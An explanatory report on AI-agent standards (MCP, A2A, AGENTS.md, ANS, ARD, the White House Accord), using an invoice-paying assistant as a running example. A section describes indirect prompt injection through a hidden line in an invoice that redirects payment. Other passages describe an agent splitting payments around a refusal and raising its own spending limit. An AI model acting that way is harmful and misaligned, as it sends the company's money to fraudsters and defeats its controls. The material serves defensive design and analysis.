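# Industry Standards for AI Agents: What They Cover, How Rivals Agree on Them and Whether They Make Agents Safer

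## The kinds of agreement and the terms they use

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as calling tools, running code or making purchases, to complete a task. Since late 2024, companies that build and use agents, many of them rivals, have been writing shared rules for them. Some rules specify the messages between an agent and other software. Others list safeguards that an organisation must maintain, and a few are promises that executives sign in public. People call all of these "standards", but what a company must do after joining one varies widely.

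### An agent that pays invoices

An assistant that pays a company's supplier invoices is an agent because it can choose how to handle each invoice and can instruct the bank to pay. When an invoice arrives by email, the assistant reads it, finds the matching purchase order in the accounting system, checks that the goods came and instructs the bank. Nobody has written out the steps for every case. If the invoice is for more than the order, the model chooses whether to query the supplier, ask a clerk or pay the lower sum. An ordinary payment script cannot make that choice, and a chatbot that can only summarise the invoice has no access to the bank.

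A single payment involves at least five firms. The developer built the model or the agent, and the deployer, here the company with bills to pay, uses it. A software vendor runs the accounting system, a bank holds the money, and the supplier sends the invoice, perhaps through its own agent.

Problems start when these firms' products have to connect. If every assistant needed its own connector to every business system, ten assistants and fifty systems would need 500 connectors. With one shared message format, each product implements the format once, for a total of 60 implementations. Firms easily agree on having a shared format because it saves all of them money.

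The bank has a harder problem, because it receives an instruction to pay €12,000 and needs to know which company the agent acts for and whether that company allowed it to spend so much. The deployer knows the limit, but the bank can check it only if the two firms express it in the same way. If a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice, the evidence is spread across the logs of several firms, and it is of little use unless those firms keep their logs in a way that lets an investigator match one firm's entries to another's.

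### Protocols, control standards and pledges

A specification is the written text of a standard, which states what a conforming product must, should or may do. A protocol is a specification of the messages that two systems exchange and their order. The best-known protocol for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), started by Anthropic, which connects AI applications to tools and data. A protocol applies only to software, and only if the firm responsible for that software chooses to implement it.

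Compliance with a protocol is easy to test. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every client request to include the protocol version it uses, and requires servers to reject any request that lacks this field with a particular error code. An engineer who can reach the accounting system's server can send it a faulty request and check the reply, without an audit or the vendor's goodwill.

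A product that breaches a protocol such as MCP usually stops working with products that follow it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP, counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers at its launch, and a product that garbles its messages can't use them. Losing that access is probably a better deterrent for a software vendor than a modest fine. But it deters only faults that show up in the messages, and a well-formed request doesn't show whether the clerk read the invoice before clicking "approve".

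A control standard is a list of safeguards and procedures that an organisation must have in place and that an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a general standard for organisations that develop or use AI. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published in 2025, deals specifically with agents. Because a control standard binds the organisation, it can cover the clerk, and it can set who reviews the assistant's payments each week and who has the authority to switch the assistant off.

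However, outsiders cannot test whether a company meets this kind of standard. An auditor needs the payment logs, the approval records and some time with the finance staff, and will usually see only a sample. If the company falls short, the auditor records the failure and may withhold the certificate. A customer whose contract requires the certificate then has a claim against the company, but the company loses little if its customers never asked for one.

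A pledge is a public commitment by companies, usually worded in general terms and without legal force. The main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that broke the Accord would risk little more than its reputation. The signatories promised to bring in outside auditors, but the text provides for no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore both report success based on quite different tests.

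Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* described the Accord as not legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding". He set up a federal task force a few days later, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the task force a role in enforcement. A company that breaks a pledge may still face bad press or awkward hearings, but only if somebody notices the breach, which is difficult when the pledge is worded in general terms.

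Precise wording does not make a standard enforceable either. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* rightly says that a standard can specify how to authenticate an agent, how to enforce its permissions and what evidence the agent must leave, but cannot determine who has to comply, who inspects or what penalty follows. A contract, a regulator or a statute settles those questions, so readers of a new agent standard should look for the answers outside the document.

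### Reading a specification

Most of the obligations in a specification depend on a few verbs in capital letters. Their usual meanings come from *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a three-page memo for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore the item, but the implementer has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional, but a product without the option has to be ready to work with a product that has it, and vice versa. MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT are the matching prohibitions.

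Bradner also told authors to use these words sparingly, and only where interoperation requires them or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. The second condition allows a payment protocol for agents to require a spending limit, even though two systems can exchange payment instructions without one.

Suppose that a specification for payment agents contained this invented sentence:

> An agent MUST obtain a named employee's approval before it pays an invoice above €10,000.

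Under this wording, one unapproved payment of €12,000 is a breach whatever the company's reasons, and a tester needs only the list of payments and the list of approvals. If the wording said SHOULD instead of MUST, the same payment might be proper, for example because the approver was on leave and the supplier was about to stop deliveries. The company would need either an approval or a good reason for each large payment, and the tester would have to judge the reason.

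Bradner's definition of SHOULD requires implementers to weigh the implications of departing from a rule, but not to record their reasoning. A company that skipped approval out of laziness can therefore come up with a respectable reason afterwards. Drafters often have to settle for SHOULD to get rivals to agree, but they can largely fix this problem by adding a second sentence: "An agent that pays without approval MUST record the reason before it pays." If the standard used MAY instead of SHOULD, approval would be entirely optional.

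A July 2026 draft of the introduction to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification gives the key words their special meaning only where they appear in capitals. The draft also says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where a host is the AI application that starts the connection. Because this "must" is in lower case, the sentence, read strictly, is a principle and not a requirement of the protocol. According to the draft, MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, and a capitalised SHOULD about building consent into applications follows them. So the most important safeguard in the invoice case, a person agreeing before the money leaves, has at most the force of a recommendation in the draft.

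A reader also has to check whether a MUST sits inside an optional part. All MCP implementations MUST support the base protocol, the rules on versions and the message patterns, and they MAY support other components. Authorisation over HTTP, the ordinary web connection, is a SHOULD, and the two sides MAY agree on a scheme of their own, so the assistant and the accounting system could do that and still conform.

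Pledges have no such definitions, so readers have to judge how binding ordinary verbs are. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for parts of the Accord. In the statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories "committed" to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. The weaker wording lets a company whose committee first meets in March say that it tried to meet the deadline.

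#### Versions

A claim to follow a standard is vague unless it names a version. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) name each version after the date of the last change that broke compatibility with older software, and the current one is 2026-07-28. They label a version Draft while they are working on it, Current when it is ready for use and Final when it is a past version that will not change. They can still make compatible changes to a Current version without renaming it, so a contract that requires "MCP 2026-07-28" would need a copy of the text attached to fix the exact wording.

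Old and new versions are in use at the same time. If the invoice assistant sends a request in a version that the accounting system's server doesn't support, the server returns a list of the versions it does support, and the assistant can try again with one of those. A deprecated feature normally stays in the specification for at least twelve months, though an expedited procedure can cut that to ninety days. This helps deployers that are slow to update their software, but it also means that a weakness the maintainers have already decided to remove can stay in use under the rules for a year or more.

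#### Extensions and conformance

An extension is an optional addition to the core text. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol gave extensions a formal process, under which each has its own identifier, maintainers and versions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Extensions Overview*, extensions are off until a developer turns them on, and software development kits can omit them and still conform. If only one side supports an extension, that side either falls back to the core behaviour or, if the extension is essential, refuses the request.

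One of the official extensions is a framework for centralised control of access in large organisations, which a finance director would want the invoice assistant to have. But conformance means meeting a specification's mandatory requirements, as shown by a test or an audit, and this extension is optional. A product labelled "Conforms to MCP" on its data sheet may therefore lack it. The director should ask which version the product follows, which extensions it turns on and which SHOULDs the vendor ignored. Vendors seldom volunteer the last answer, which is usually the most informative.

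### What an agreement may cover

Agreements about agents deal with some or all of seven functions. In the invoice case they come out as follows.

- Connection is the exchange of messages between the assistant and the accounting system, the bank or a supplier's agent.
- Identity lets the bank establish which agent is sending the instruction and which company stands behind it.
- Authority is about what the agent may do. The company gives it delegated authority, meaning permission to act for the company within stated limits, such as paying known suppliers up to €10,000.
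- Records show afterwards what the agent read, what it did and who approved it.
- Containment keeps the agent inside the systems it needs, so that an assistant with access to invoices cannot wander into the payroll.
- Stopping means that a person can halt the agent and withdraw its access, including when a payment is half finished.
- Incident reporting determines whom the company tells when something goes wrong, and how soon.

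For incident reporting, US government guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight without an operator or attacker directing it. If the assistant were built on a sufficiently capable model and gave itself a higher spending limit to clear a backlog, that could qualify. Paying a criminal who had hidden instructions in an invoice would not, because an attacker directed the payment, even if the company lost just as much money.

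An agreement on one function can appear to cover the next. MCP messages have a field for the name and version of the client software, but it doesn't establish identity, because the sender fills it in and the protocol doesn't check it. The MCP specification advises against relying on this field for security decisions. Work on the later functions is more recent. Biometric Update reported that the security standards group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, went from eight work items on agents to 25 in a year, and that the work now extends to monitoring behaviour, auditable records and the ability to suspend an agent.

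### The main agreements, November 2024 to December 2026

None of the agreements below is legally binding on its own, but a company can make most of them binding by writing them into a contract. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is still a plan. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with two rivals (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites sources who hoped it would launch by early 2027.

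Who joins an agreement matters as much as what kind of agreement it is. Microsoft is a leading member of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), but Microsoft's chief executive did not sign the Accord, although he attended the White House meeting in September.

| Date | Agreement | Parties | Kind | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | MCP | Anthropic; open to any implementer | Protocol | None |
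| April 2025 | Agent2Agent (A2A), for messages and tasks passed between agents | Google; open to any implementer | Protocol | None |
| 2025 | AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company; organisations that seek certification | Control standard | None unless a contract requires it |
| August 2025 | AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents | OpenAI; open to any project | File convention, closest to a protocol | None |
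| 9 December 2025 | AAIF | Linux Foundation, with projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI; other members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft | Forum that hosts protocols and other projects | None over how members build agents |
| 28 July 2026 | MCP, version 2026-07-28 | The protocol's maintainers, under the AAIF | Protocol (revision) | None |
| September 2026 | SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned self-regulatory body | None so far |
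| 29 September 2026 | The Accord | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Pledge | Not legally enforceable |
| 3 December 2026 | Milestones for the Accord | US administration; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed in place of xAI) | Pledge with dates | None announced |

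## Connecting agents to tools and to one another

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is already part of much ordinary software. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the code that programmers use to add the protocol to a product. That figure overstates real use, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Still, when a company drafts rules for agents, its products will often use MCP already, and the rules will have to work with what MCP does and doesn't do.

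### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP has servers and clients as well as the host, which here is the invoice assistant. A server is a program that offers another system's functions, such as those of the accounting system, to AI applications. For each server, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server, and the model never contacts a server directly. An assistant that needs email, accounts and the bank therefore runs three clients.

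The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keep the full conversation with the host. A server should not read all of it or see into other servers. This protects confidentiality, since the bank doesn't need to read the company's email, but it also prevents the bank's server from comparing a payment with the invoice behind it. Only the host has access to both, and it is also responsible for permissions, consent and security policy. Most of the arrangement's safety therefore depends on one piece of software, which the developer or deployer controls.

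### Describing a tool and calling it

To find out what a server can do, the client sends it a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. The bank's server might offer this invented tool:

```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "description": "Pay a supplier invoice from the company's account",
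  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "account", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

Software can check a call against the schema, so it can reject a payment with no account number. The model reads the description to decide when the tool is useful, but no schema can show that the description is accurate. A server may also attach annotations about how a tool behaves. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients MUST treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The client decides which servers to trust.

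When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which can contain text, images or structured data. If the server has published a schema for the tool's output, its structured results MUST match it, and the client SHOULD check that they do.

Model Context Protocol reports failures in two ways. A request for an unknown tool, or one with the wrong structure, produces a protocol error. A problem in the work itself, such as a date in the wrong format, produces an ordinary result with an error flag, which clients SHOULD pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. The protocol also reports breaches of business rules this second way, which is a little awkward for anyone who relies on those rules as controls. The model receives "Amount exceeds the purchase order" the same way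 it receives a typing error, and if it is good at fixing errors, it may change the amount or split the payment. If a refusal is meant to be final, the server has to keep rejecting the model's later attempts.

A server can also reply with a request for more input, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. The client then resends the original call with the answer attached.

### Authorisation

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a program on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from its surroundings, such as the computer's settings. For servers reached over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1, a version of the framework behind the familiar screens that ask whether an app may access an account. If the bank's server uses it, the exchange runs roughly like this:

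1. The client sends a request without credentials. The bank's server refuses it and tells the client where to find a document about access.
2. That document names an authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. The bank may run it, or another firm may.
3. The client opens a page from the authorisation server in a browser, where a finance officer signs in and approves the request.
4. The authorisation server returns a short code, and the client exchanges it for an access token. The client also has to prove that it began the exchange, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
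5. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the bank's server checks it each time.

The client must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. An attacker who steals a token for the accounting system therefore can't use it at the bank, as long as the bank's server makes this check.

A token lists permissions as scopes, which are short labels such as `files:read`. The server chooses the labels and their meaning, and MCP has no standard scope for "supplier payments up to €10,000". A bank could still create one, because the specification lets a server determine which scopes a call needs from the call's arguments. The bank's server could accept a payment of €8,400 but refuse one of €12,000 and name the additional scope it requires. The client would then send the finance officer back to the sign-in page to approve it.

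If a server is carelessly configured, however, the invoice assistant can end up with administrator rights even when the client follows the recommended procedure. If the server doesn't specify any scopes when it first refuses a request, the client SHOULD ask for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake, because a thief can do far more with a stolen token that has broad access.

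### The July 2026 version

Under earlier versions, a client and a server began with a handshake, exchanging versions and capabilities. The server could then give the client a session number to include in later requests. This works for a single server, but a large service runs many copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. If a request reached a copy that had no record of the session, that copy couldn't interpret it, so all the copies had to share their session records. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change described this bookkeeping as a common source of bugs and memory leaks.

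Version 2026-07-28 removes the handshake and the session. Every request now includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Engineers call such a protocol stateless. Clients can find out in advance what a server supports by sending a new request, `server/discover`, which is optional for clients but which every server MUST implement. The method and the tool's name now also appear in the headers of a web request, the short labels before the content, where a company's gateway can read them with little processing.

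Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next. The server now creates a handle, such as the number of a payment batch, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. If someone else guesses the number, a server that doesn't check who sent it may let them change the batch. The security guide says a server MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as proof of identity and SHOULD tie each handle to the user who created it.

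Akamai argued that the new design removes old risks such as session hijacking but leaves developers to build critical boundaries themselves. Akamai sells security services, so it has an interest in saying this. But handles support its argument, because a server that skips the recommended check works normally until someone abuses it.

Lost connections can cause duplicate payments. Earlier versions of Model Context Protocol allowed a client to resume an interrupted reply, but the protocol now requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new number. If the bank had already paid when the connection broke, the new request looks like a second payment. The bank's developers can prevent this by refusing to pay the same `invoice_id` twice, but they have to anticipate the problem.

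The new extensions framework keeps the core small and lets optional features change at their own pace. The maintainers moved Tasks, a feature for long-running work, from the core into an extension. Another extension lets a server supply an interactive form or chart inside the conversation. A third provides what Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP Extensions* (2026) describes as authorisation between machines "without a user in the loop". It would suit an assistant that pays invoices overnight, but it also removes the sign-in page where a finance officer would have given approval.

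In a smaller change, the new version documents how a request can carry a trace identifier, a number that each firm handling the request can write in its logs. An investigator could then match the assistant's entry for a payment to the bank's, if both firms kept the number.

### Agent2Agent

A supplier's agent is hard to treat as a tool because it may need to ask questions, take two days to answer and keep its workings private. Google designed the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for this situation.

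An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, normally at a standard place on its owner's website. The card gives the agent's name, provider and address, describes its skills and lists the login methods it accepts. The provider can optionally sign the card so that readers can detect tampering. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.

The receiving agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own number. A task is usually "submitted" and then "working". It can pause if the agent needs more input or another login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A task can't restart once it ends, so a follow-up question opens a new one, which can refer to the same conversation. To follow progress, the sender can check periodically, keep a connection open or ask for notifications.

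Suppose an invoice is €600 more than the order. The assistant sends a query to the supplier's agent, which opens a task and pauses it to request the delivery note number. The assistant replies, and the next day the supplier's agent returns a corrected invoice and marks the task completed. A2A doesn't check whether the new invoice is right, so "completed" means only that the supplier's agent treats the work as finished.

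In this example the assistant uses MCP to reach its own company's accounts and A2A to reach the supplier's agent, which may well use MCP internally. The two protocols overlap. A developer can offer an agent as a single MCP tool, and MCP's Tasks extension now handles long jobs that need further input along the way. A2A is a more natural fit than MCP for conversations between two firms' agents, but it is often an unnecessary layer for systems inside one company.

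### AGENTS.md and Open Responses

AGENTS.md is a text file that programmers put in a software project to guide coding agents. It might explain how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. The format has no required headings and no means of enforcement, so a model may ignore an instruction such as "do not edit the payments folder". A project that needs a firm rule should set it in the file permissions. Anyone who can edit the file can also redirect the agents that read it, so changes to it should get the same review as changes to the code.

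Open Responses, which OpenAI launched with several other companies in January 2026, covers the connection between an application and a model. It builds on OpenAI's Responses interface and sets a common format for sending requests to a model and receiving text and tool requests in return. A developer could use it to replace the model behind the invoice assistant without rewriting most of the code around it. The format doesn't determine which tool requests the application should carry out.

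### Mandatory and recommended security measures

The MCP rules in the table below come from the Model Context Protocol's pages on tools and authorisation and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). The A2A rules come from version 0.3, published in July 2025, so a company should check them against the version it adopts. MCP's rules on tokens apply only where a server uses MCP authorisation.

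| Measure | Who must act | Force | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP: reject tokens meant for another server | Server | MUST | Yes |
| MCP: never forward the client's token to another service | Server | MUST NOT | Only with access to the server |
| MCP: prove that the same client began and finished the login | Client | MUST | Yes |
| MCP: validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Server | MUST | In part |
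| MCP: distrust tool annotations from untrusted servers | Client | MUST | No |
| MCP: issue short-lived access tokens | Authorisation server | SHOULD | Yes |
| MCP: let a person refuse a tool call | Application | SHOULD | Only by using the application |
| MCP: show the user a tool's inputs before the call | Client | SHOULD | Only by using the application |
| MCP: log tool use for audit | Client | SHOULD | Only with the logs |
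| A2A: encrypt connections in production | Both sides | MUST | Yes |
| A2A: authenticate every request by the methods on the card | Server | MUST | Yes |
| A2A: check the server's security certificate | Client | SHOULD | In part |

The strictest MCP rules are about credentials. For example, a server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client", and an engineer with access to the server can check whether it does. Other rules are worded much more loosely, such as the one that servers MUST implement "proper access controls". The text doesn't define "proper", so two testers could disagree about the same server. A2A also has a gap, because its authentication rule depends on the methods that the agent's card declares, and an agent that declares none has nothing to enforce.

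Measures that involve a person are mostly recommendations. Under the current text on tools, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. MCP requires consent in two situations. An application that offers one-click installation of a local server MUST show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it, and certain servers that pass requests on to other services MUST obtain consent for each new client. Both rules apply to the decision to connect, while approval of a particular action, such as paying an invoice, is only recommended.

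#### Why the protocol cannot enforce consent

The draft introduction to MCP acknowledged that the protocol cannot enforce consent. This is because users give consent on the host's screen, before the host sends any message. A bank, for example, receives the same call to `create_payment` whether or not a clerk looked at the invoice.

Adding an "approved" field to the message wouldn't help, because the host would fill it in. A server can respond to a call by asking for confirmation, but the confirmation also comes through the client, which could produce it without asking anyone.

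The bank gets better evidence if it deals with the finance officer directly. It can demand an additional scope, so that the officer has to sign in at the authorisation server, or it can ask the client to send the officer to a page on the bank's own site. MCP supports both methods. Neither is foolproof, since an agent that controls the officer's browser might also click the button, but with either one the bank no longer has to rely on what the host reports. For large payments, a bank should probably insist on one of them.

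### An invoice, message by message

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a company an invoice for €8,400. The company's assistant has MCP connections to the mail and accounting systems and the bank. The table shows the steps in the payment, omitting the version and capability fields that every request must include.

| Step | Message | What MCP fixes | What it leaves to the application or server |
|---|---|---|---|
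| 1. Find the tools | `tools/list` to each server | The form of the request and the reply | Which servers to connect; which tools to show the model |
| 2. Get access to the bank | Refusal, sign-in, token | The order of the steps and the checks on the token, if the bank uses MCP authorisation | Whether to require authorisation; what each scope permits; who signs in |
| 3. Read the invoice | `tools/call` to the mail server, which returns text | The form of the call and the result | Whether the invoice is genuine; how the host presents the text to the model |
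| 4. Find the order | `tools/call` to the accounting server, which returns structured data | That the data match the server's output schema, if it has one | Whether the order is correct; how the model compares it with the invoice |
| 5. Decide to pay | None | Nothing | The model's choice; the company's limits; the approval screen, which is a SHOULD |
| 6. Pay | `tools/call` to the bank for `create_payment` | The form of the call; the duty to validate inputs; the token check, if the bank uses MCP authorisation | Whether the account belongs to the supplier; whether the company has paid already |
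| 7. Confirm, if the bank asks | A request for input, then the call again with the answer | The form of the question and the answer; a new request number | Whether a person answered |
| 8. Finish | A result with the payment reference | The form of the result and the error flag | Telling the clerk; keeping a log, which is a SHOULD |

Step 5, which the finance director cares about most, involves no MCP message. The model compares the invoice with the order and decides what to do, and MCP applies again only when the client sends the call. A contract that requires MCP conformance therefore doesn't cover how the assistant decides to spend €8,400, and the company has to write those rules separately.

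The company can, however, use the form of the request in step 6 to enforce its own limits. Since the tool's name is in the request header, a company gateway could block every call to `create_payment` outside office hours. The bank's server can also require the client to copy an input into a header. If the bank marks `amount_cents` for copying, the gateway can stop any payment above 1,000,000 cents, or €10,000, without reading the rest of the message. MCP allows this copying for whole numbers but not for decimals, which is a good reason to state amounts in cents. These limits hold even when the model makes a bad decision, as long as the assistant has no other route to the bank.

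### Instructions hidden in a document

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice and includes an instruction, perhaps in type too small for a clerk to notice, for the model to pay a different account. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. The model receives its user's request and the invoice as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably identify which parts it should follow.

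If the assistant falls for the fraud, every message can still conform to MCP. The mail server returns the invoice as correctly formatted text. The call to the bank includes the account number and amount that the schema requires, along with a valid token that the finance officer approved, and the payment is below the limit. The whole exchange would pass an MCP conformance test even though the money would go to the fraudster.

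MCP's mandatory checks don't catch this. Servers MUST sanitise their outputs, but the usual techniques detect dangerous code or malformed data, and "please use our new account" is neither, and is a sentence honest suppliers also send. Checking the result against a schema doesn't catch it either, because a text field accepts any text.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists "Input/Instruction Boundary Distinction Failure" as a separate threat from failures to validate or sanitise input. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's security, the underlying difficulty is that the meaning of the text, not program code, determines what happens next. Yet the guide from MCP's maintainers mostly covers attacks involving logins, tokens, web addresses and local software, and has no section on prompt injection.

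A future version of MCP could label text by its source. MCP already allows notes on content's intended audience, priority and last modification date, so a note on whether to trust the content would be easy to add. A host could use that label to keep outside text away from the payment tool, but the label wouldn't ensure that the model treated the text accordingly.

A2A has the same weakness, and the sentence can be hidden in more places. The supplier's agent writes its own card, its messages and the documents it returns, and the assistant's model may read all of them. This is why the A2A project's sample code comes with a warning to treat data from an outside agent as untrusted.

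This problem isn't unique to MCP. Email standards don't stop fraudulent messages either, and no message format could determine whether a supplier has really changed banks. But a buyer who sees "MCP-conformant" on a data sheet may assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. An approval screen helps if the clerk checks the account number, but the clerk may not after two hundred correct invoices. The company's payment software can provide a more reliable check by comparing the account with the one on file for that supplier and refusing any mismatch until an employee has called the supplier on a number already in the company's records.

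## Establishing who an agent is and what it may do

A bank that receives a payment instruction from an invoice assistant needs to know which agent sent it, which company operates that agent, which person or company the agent is acting for, and what that person or company has allowed it to do. The industry tends to group all four questions under "agent identity", and a firm that has answered the first can easily assume it has answered the rest.

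Establishing an agent's identity and permissions can involve several parties. For example, a software vendor might operate version 2.3 of a payments assistant for a furniture maker, which has limited the assistant to known suppliers and €10,000 per payment. If the bank learns only that a message came from version 2.3, it still doesn't know whether to pay.

PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports a PYMNTS Intelligence finding that only 23% of merchants could clearly identify traffic from AI. One reason is that an agent often signs in with its user's password and one-time code. The login then looks like an ordinary human one, and nothing in the session records that an agent took part, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026).

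Five designs each cover part of the problem.

| Design | Which agent? | Who operates it? | For whom does it act? | What has that person allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service (ANS), a naming system | Yes, by registered version | In part: who controls its domain | No | No |
| Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a search system | A name and address; proof is optional | In part: the publisher's domain | No | No |
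| OAuth delegation | Yes, if the agent must identify itself | In part | Yes | Yes, as finely as the server's scopes allow |
| Personal Agent Protocol, for consumers' agents | Yes | In part | Yes, the customer who signs in | Viewing, making changes or both |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for purchases | Not its main purpose | Not its main purpose | Yes, the person who signs | Yes, the terms of a purchase |

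### Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent to an internet domain, much as a certificate ties a website to its address. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The invoicing agent presents a web address with a valid certificate, and the payment agent must decide whether that agent belongs to the supplier or to an impostor.

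Suppose the supplier owns `supplier.example` and wants to register its invoicing agent. Under the April 2026 draft, registration and checking go like this:

1. **Proof of domain control.** The supplier applies to a registration authority, an organisation that checks and records agents. The authority sets a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can meet, such as adding a particular value to its records in DNS, the internet's address book. Websites already get their certificates this way.
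2. **Two certificates.** A public certificate authority certifies the domain, as it would for any secure website. A private authority issues a second certificate for the agent itself. It has to be a private one because the rules for public website certificates don't allow names of the kind ANS uses.
3. **A versioned name.** The second certificate contains a name such as `ans://v1.4.2.invoices.supplier.example`. If the supplier changes the agent's code or configuration, it must register a new version and get a new certificate.
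4. **An entry in a public log.** The authority records the registration in a log that allows additions but no alterations or deletions. Anyone can ask for a mathematical proof that an entry is there. Even for a log of a billion entries, the proof takes up less than a kilobyte.
5. **The receiver's check.** The payment agent checks the supplier's agent before it connects, and chooses how thoroughly to do so.

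Courtney and colleagues define three levels for the last step. Bronze is the ordinary website certificate check. Silver also compares the certificate with a fingerprint of it in the domain's DNS records, which works only if the domain's owner signs those records. Gold adds a check of the public log. The levels describe what the receiver checked, so a supplier can't honestly advertise a "Gold agent", and two customers may reach different levels with the same agent. If the log is unreachable, the payment agent falls back to the first two checks and records this. For a $50,000 payment it should probably wait instead, since an attacker may have made the log unreachable.

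#### What a registration proves

ANS doesn't solve the $50,000 problem by itself. A fraudster who buys `supplier-billing.example` controls that domain and can pass the first step as easily as the real supplier. The minimum registration needs a domain, a version, one address for the agent and a certificate request. The supplier can also add an optional Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies an organisation whatever domains it uses.

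The payment agent therefore has to know the supplier's real domain already, ideally from the company's own supplier file. ANS then helps, because the fraudster can't register an agent under a domain that somebody else controls. The log also helps a little, because a company could hold any large payment to an agent that first appeared in the log last week.

Version numbers have a similar limit. Courtney and colleagues want to catch a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires the supplier to register the change but relies on the supplier to do so. The log can prove which version the supplier declared and when. Monitoring services compare the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but neither the records nor the description shows what code is running. The draft leaves checks on the running software to future work.

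The design does not cover permission. When an agent acts for a person, the person's authorisation is carried in a separate delegation token. It's FOSS likewise reports that, in the version the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November 2026, the receiving system decides what the agent may do, and platforms have to add that check themselves. A bank that carries out a Gold check on the invoice assistant would therefore not learn about the €10,000 limit from it.

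Anyone implementing ANS should also look for the latest text. The April document was an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and was due to expire on 15 October 2026. That draft defined its own DNS record for finding an agent. It's FOSS reported that by November the main records used a format from a separate project called DNS-AID, and ANS added only a record that points to the log.

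### Agentic Resource Discovery

The assistant needs a name before it can check it. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a way to find agents and tools that nobody has connected in advance. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* compares the current situation to separate registries, each confined to one company's platform.

Under ARD, a company publishes a catalogue file, `ai-catalog.json`, at a standard place on its website. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) requires each entry to have a display name, a type (such as an A2A agent or an MCP server) and an identifier that includes the publisher's domain. The supplier's identifier might be `urn:ai:supplier.example:billing:invoices`. The entry also contains either the agent's full description or a link to it, and can list a few sample requests that the agent handles well.

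Registries collect these files and build a searchable index. The furniture maker's assistant could ask a registry for "an agent that answers questions about packaging invoices", restrict the results to A2A agents and receive a ranked list. A registry can also refer the assistant to other registries. Agents search a registry mainly because a model can't read thousands of tool descriptions every time it needs a tool.

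Each result has a relevance score from 0 to 100, which agents MUST NOT treat as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. The rule is sensible but hard to test. An agent that always connects to the top result is in effect using the score as a trust rating, but from outside it looks the same as an agent that selects carefully and happens to favour the top result.

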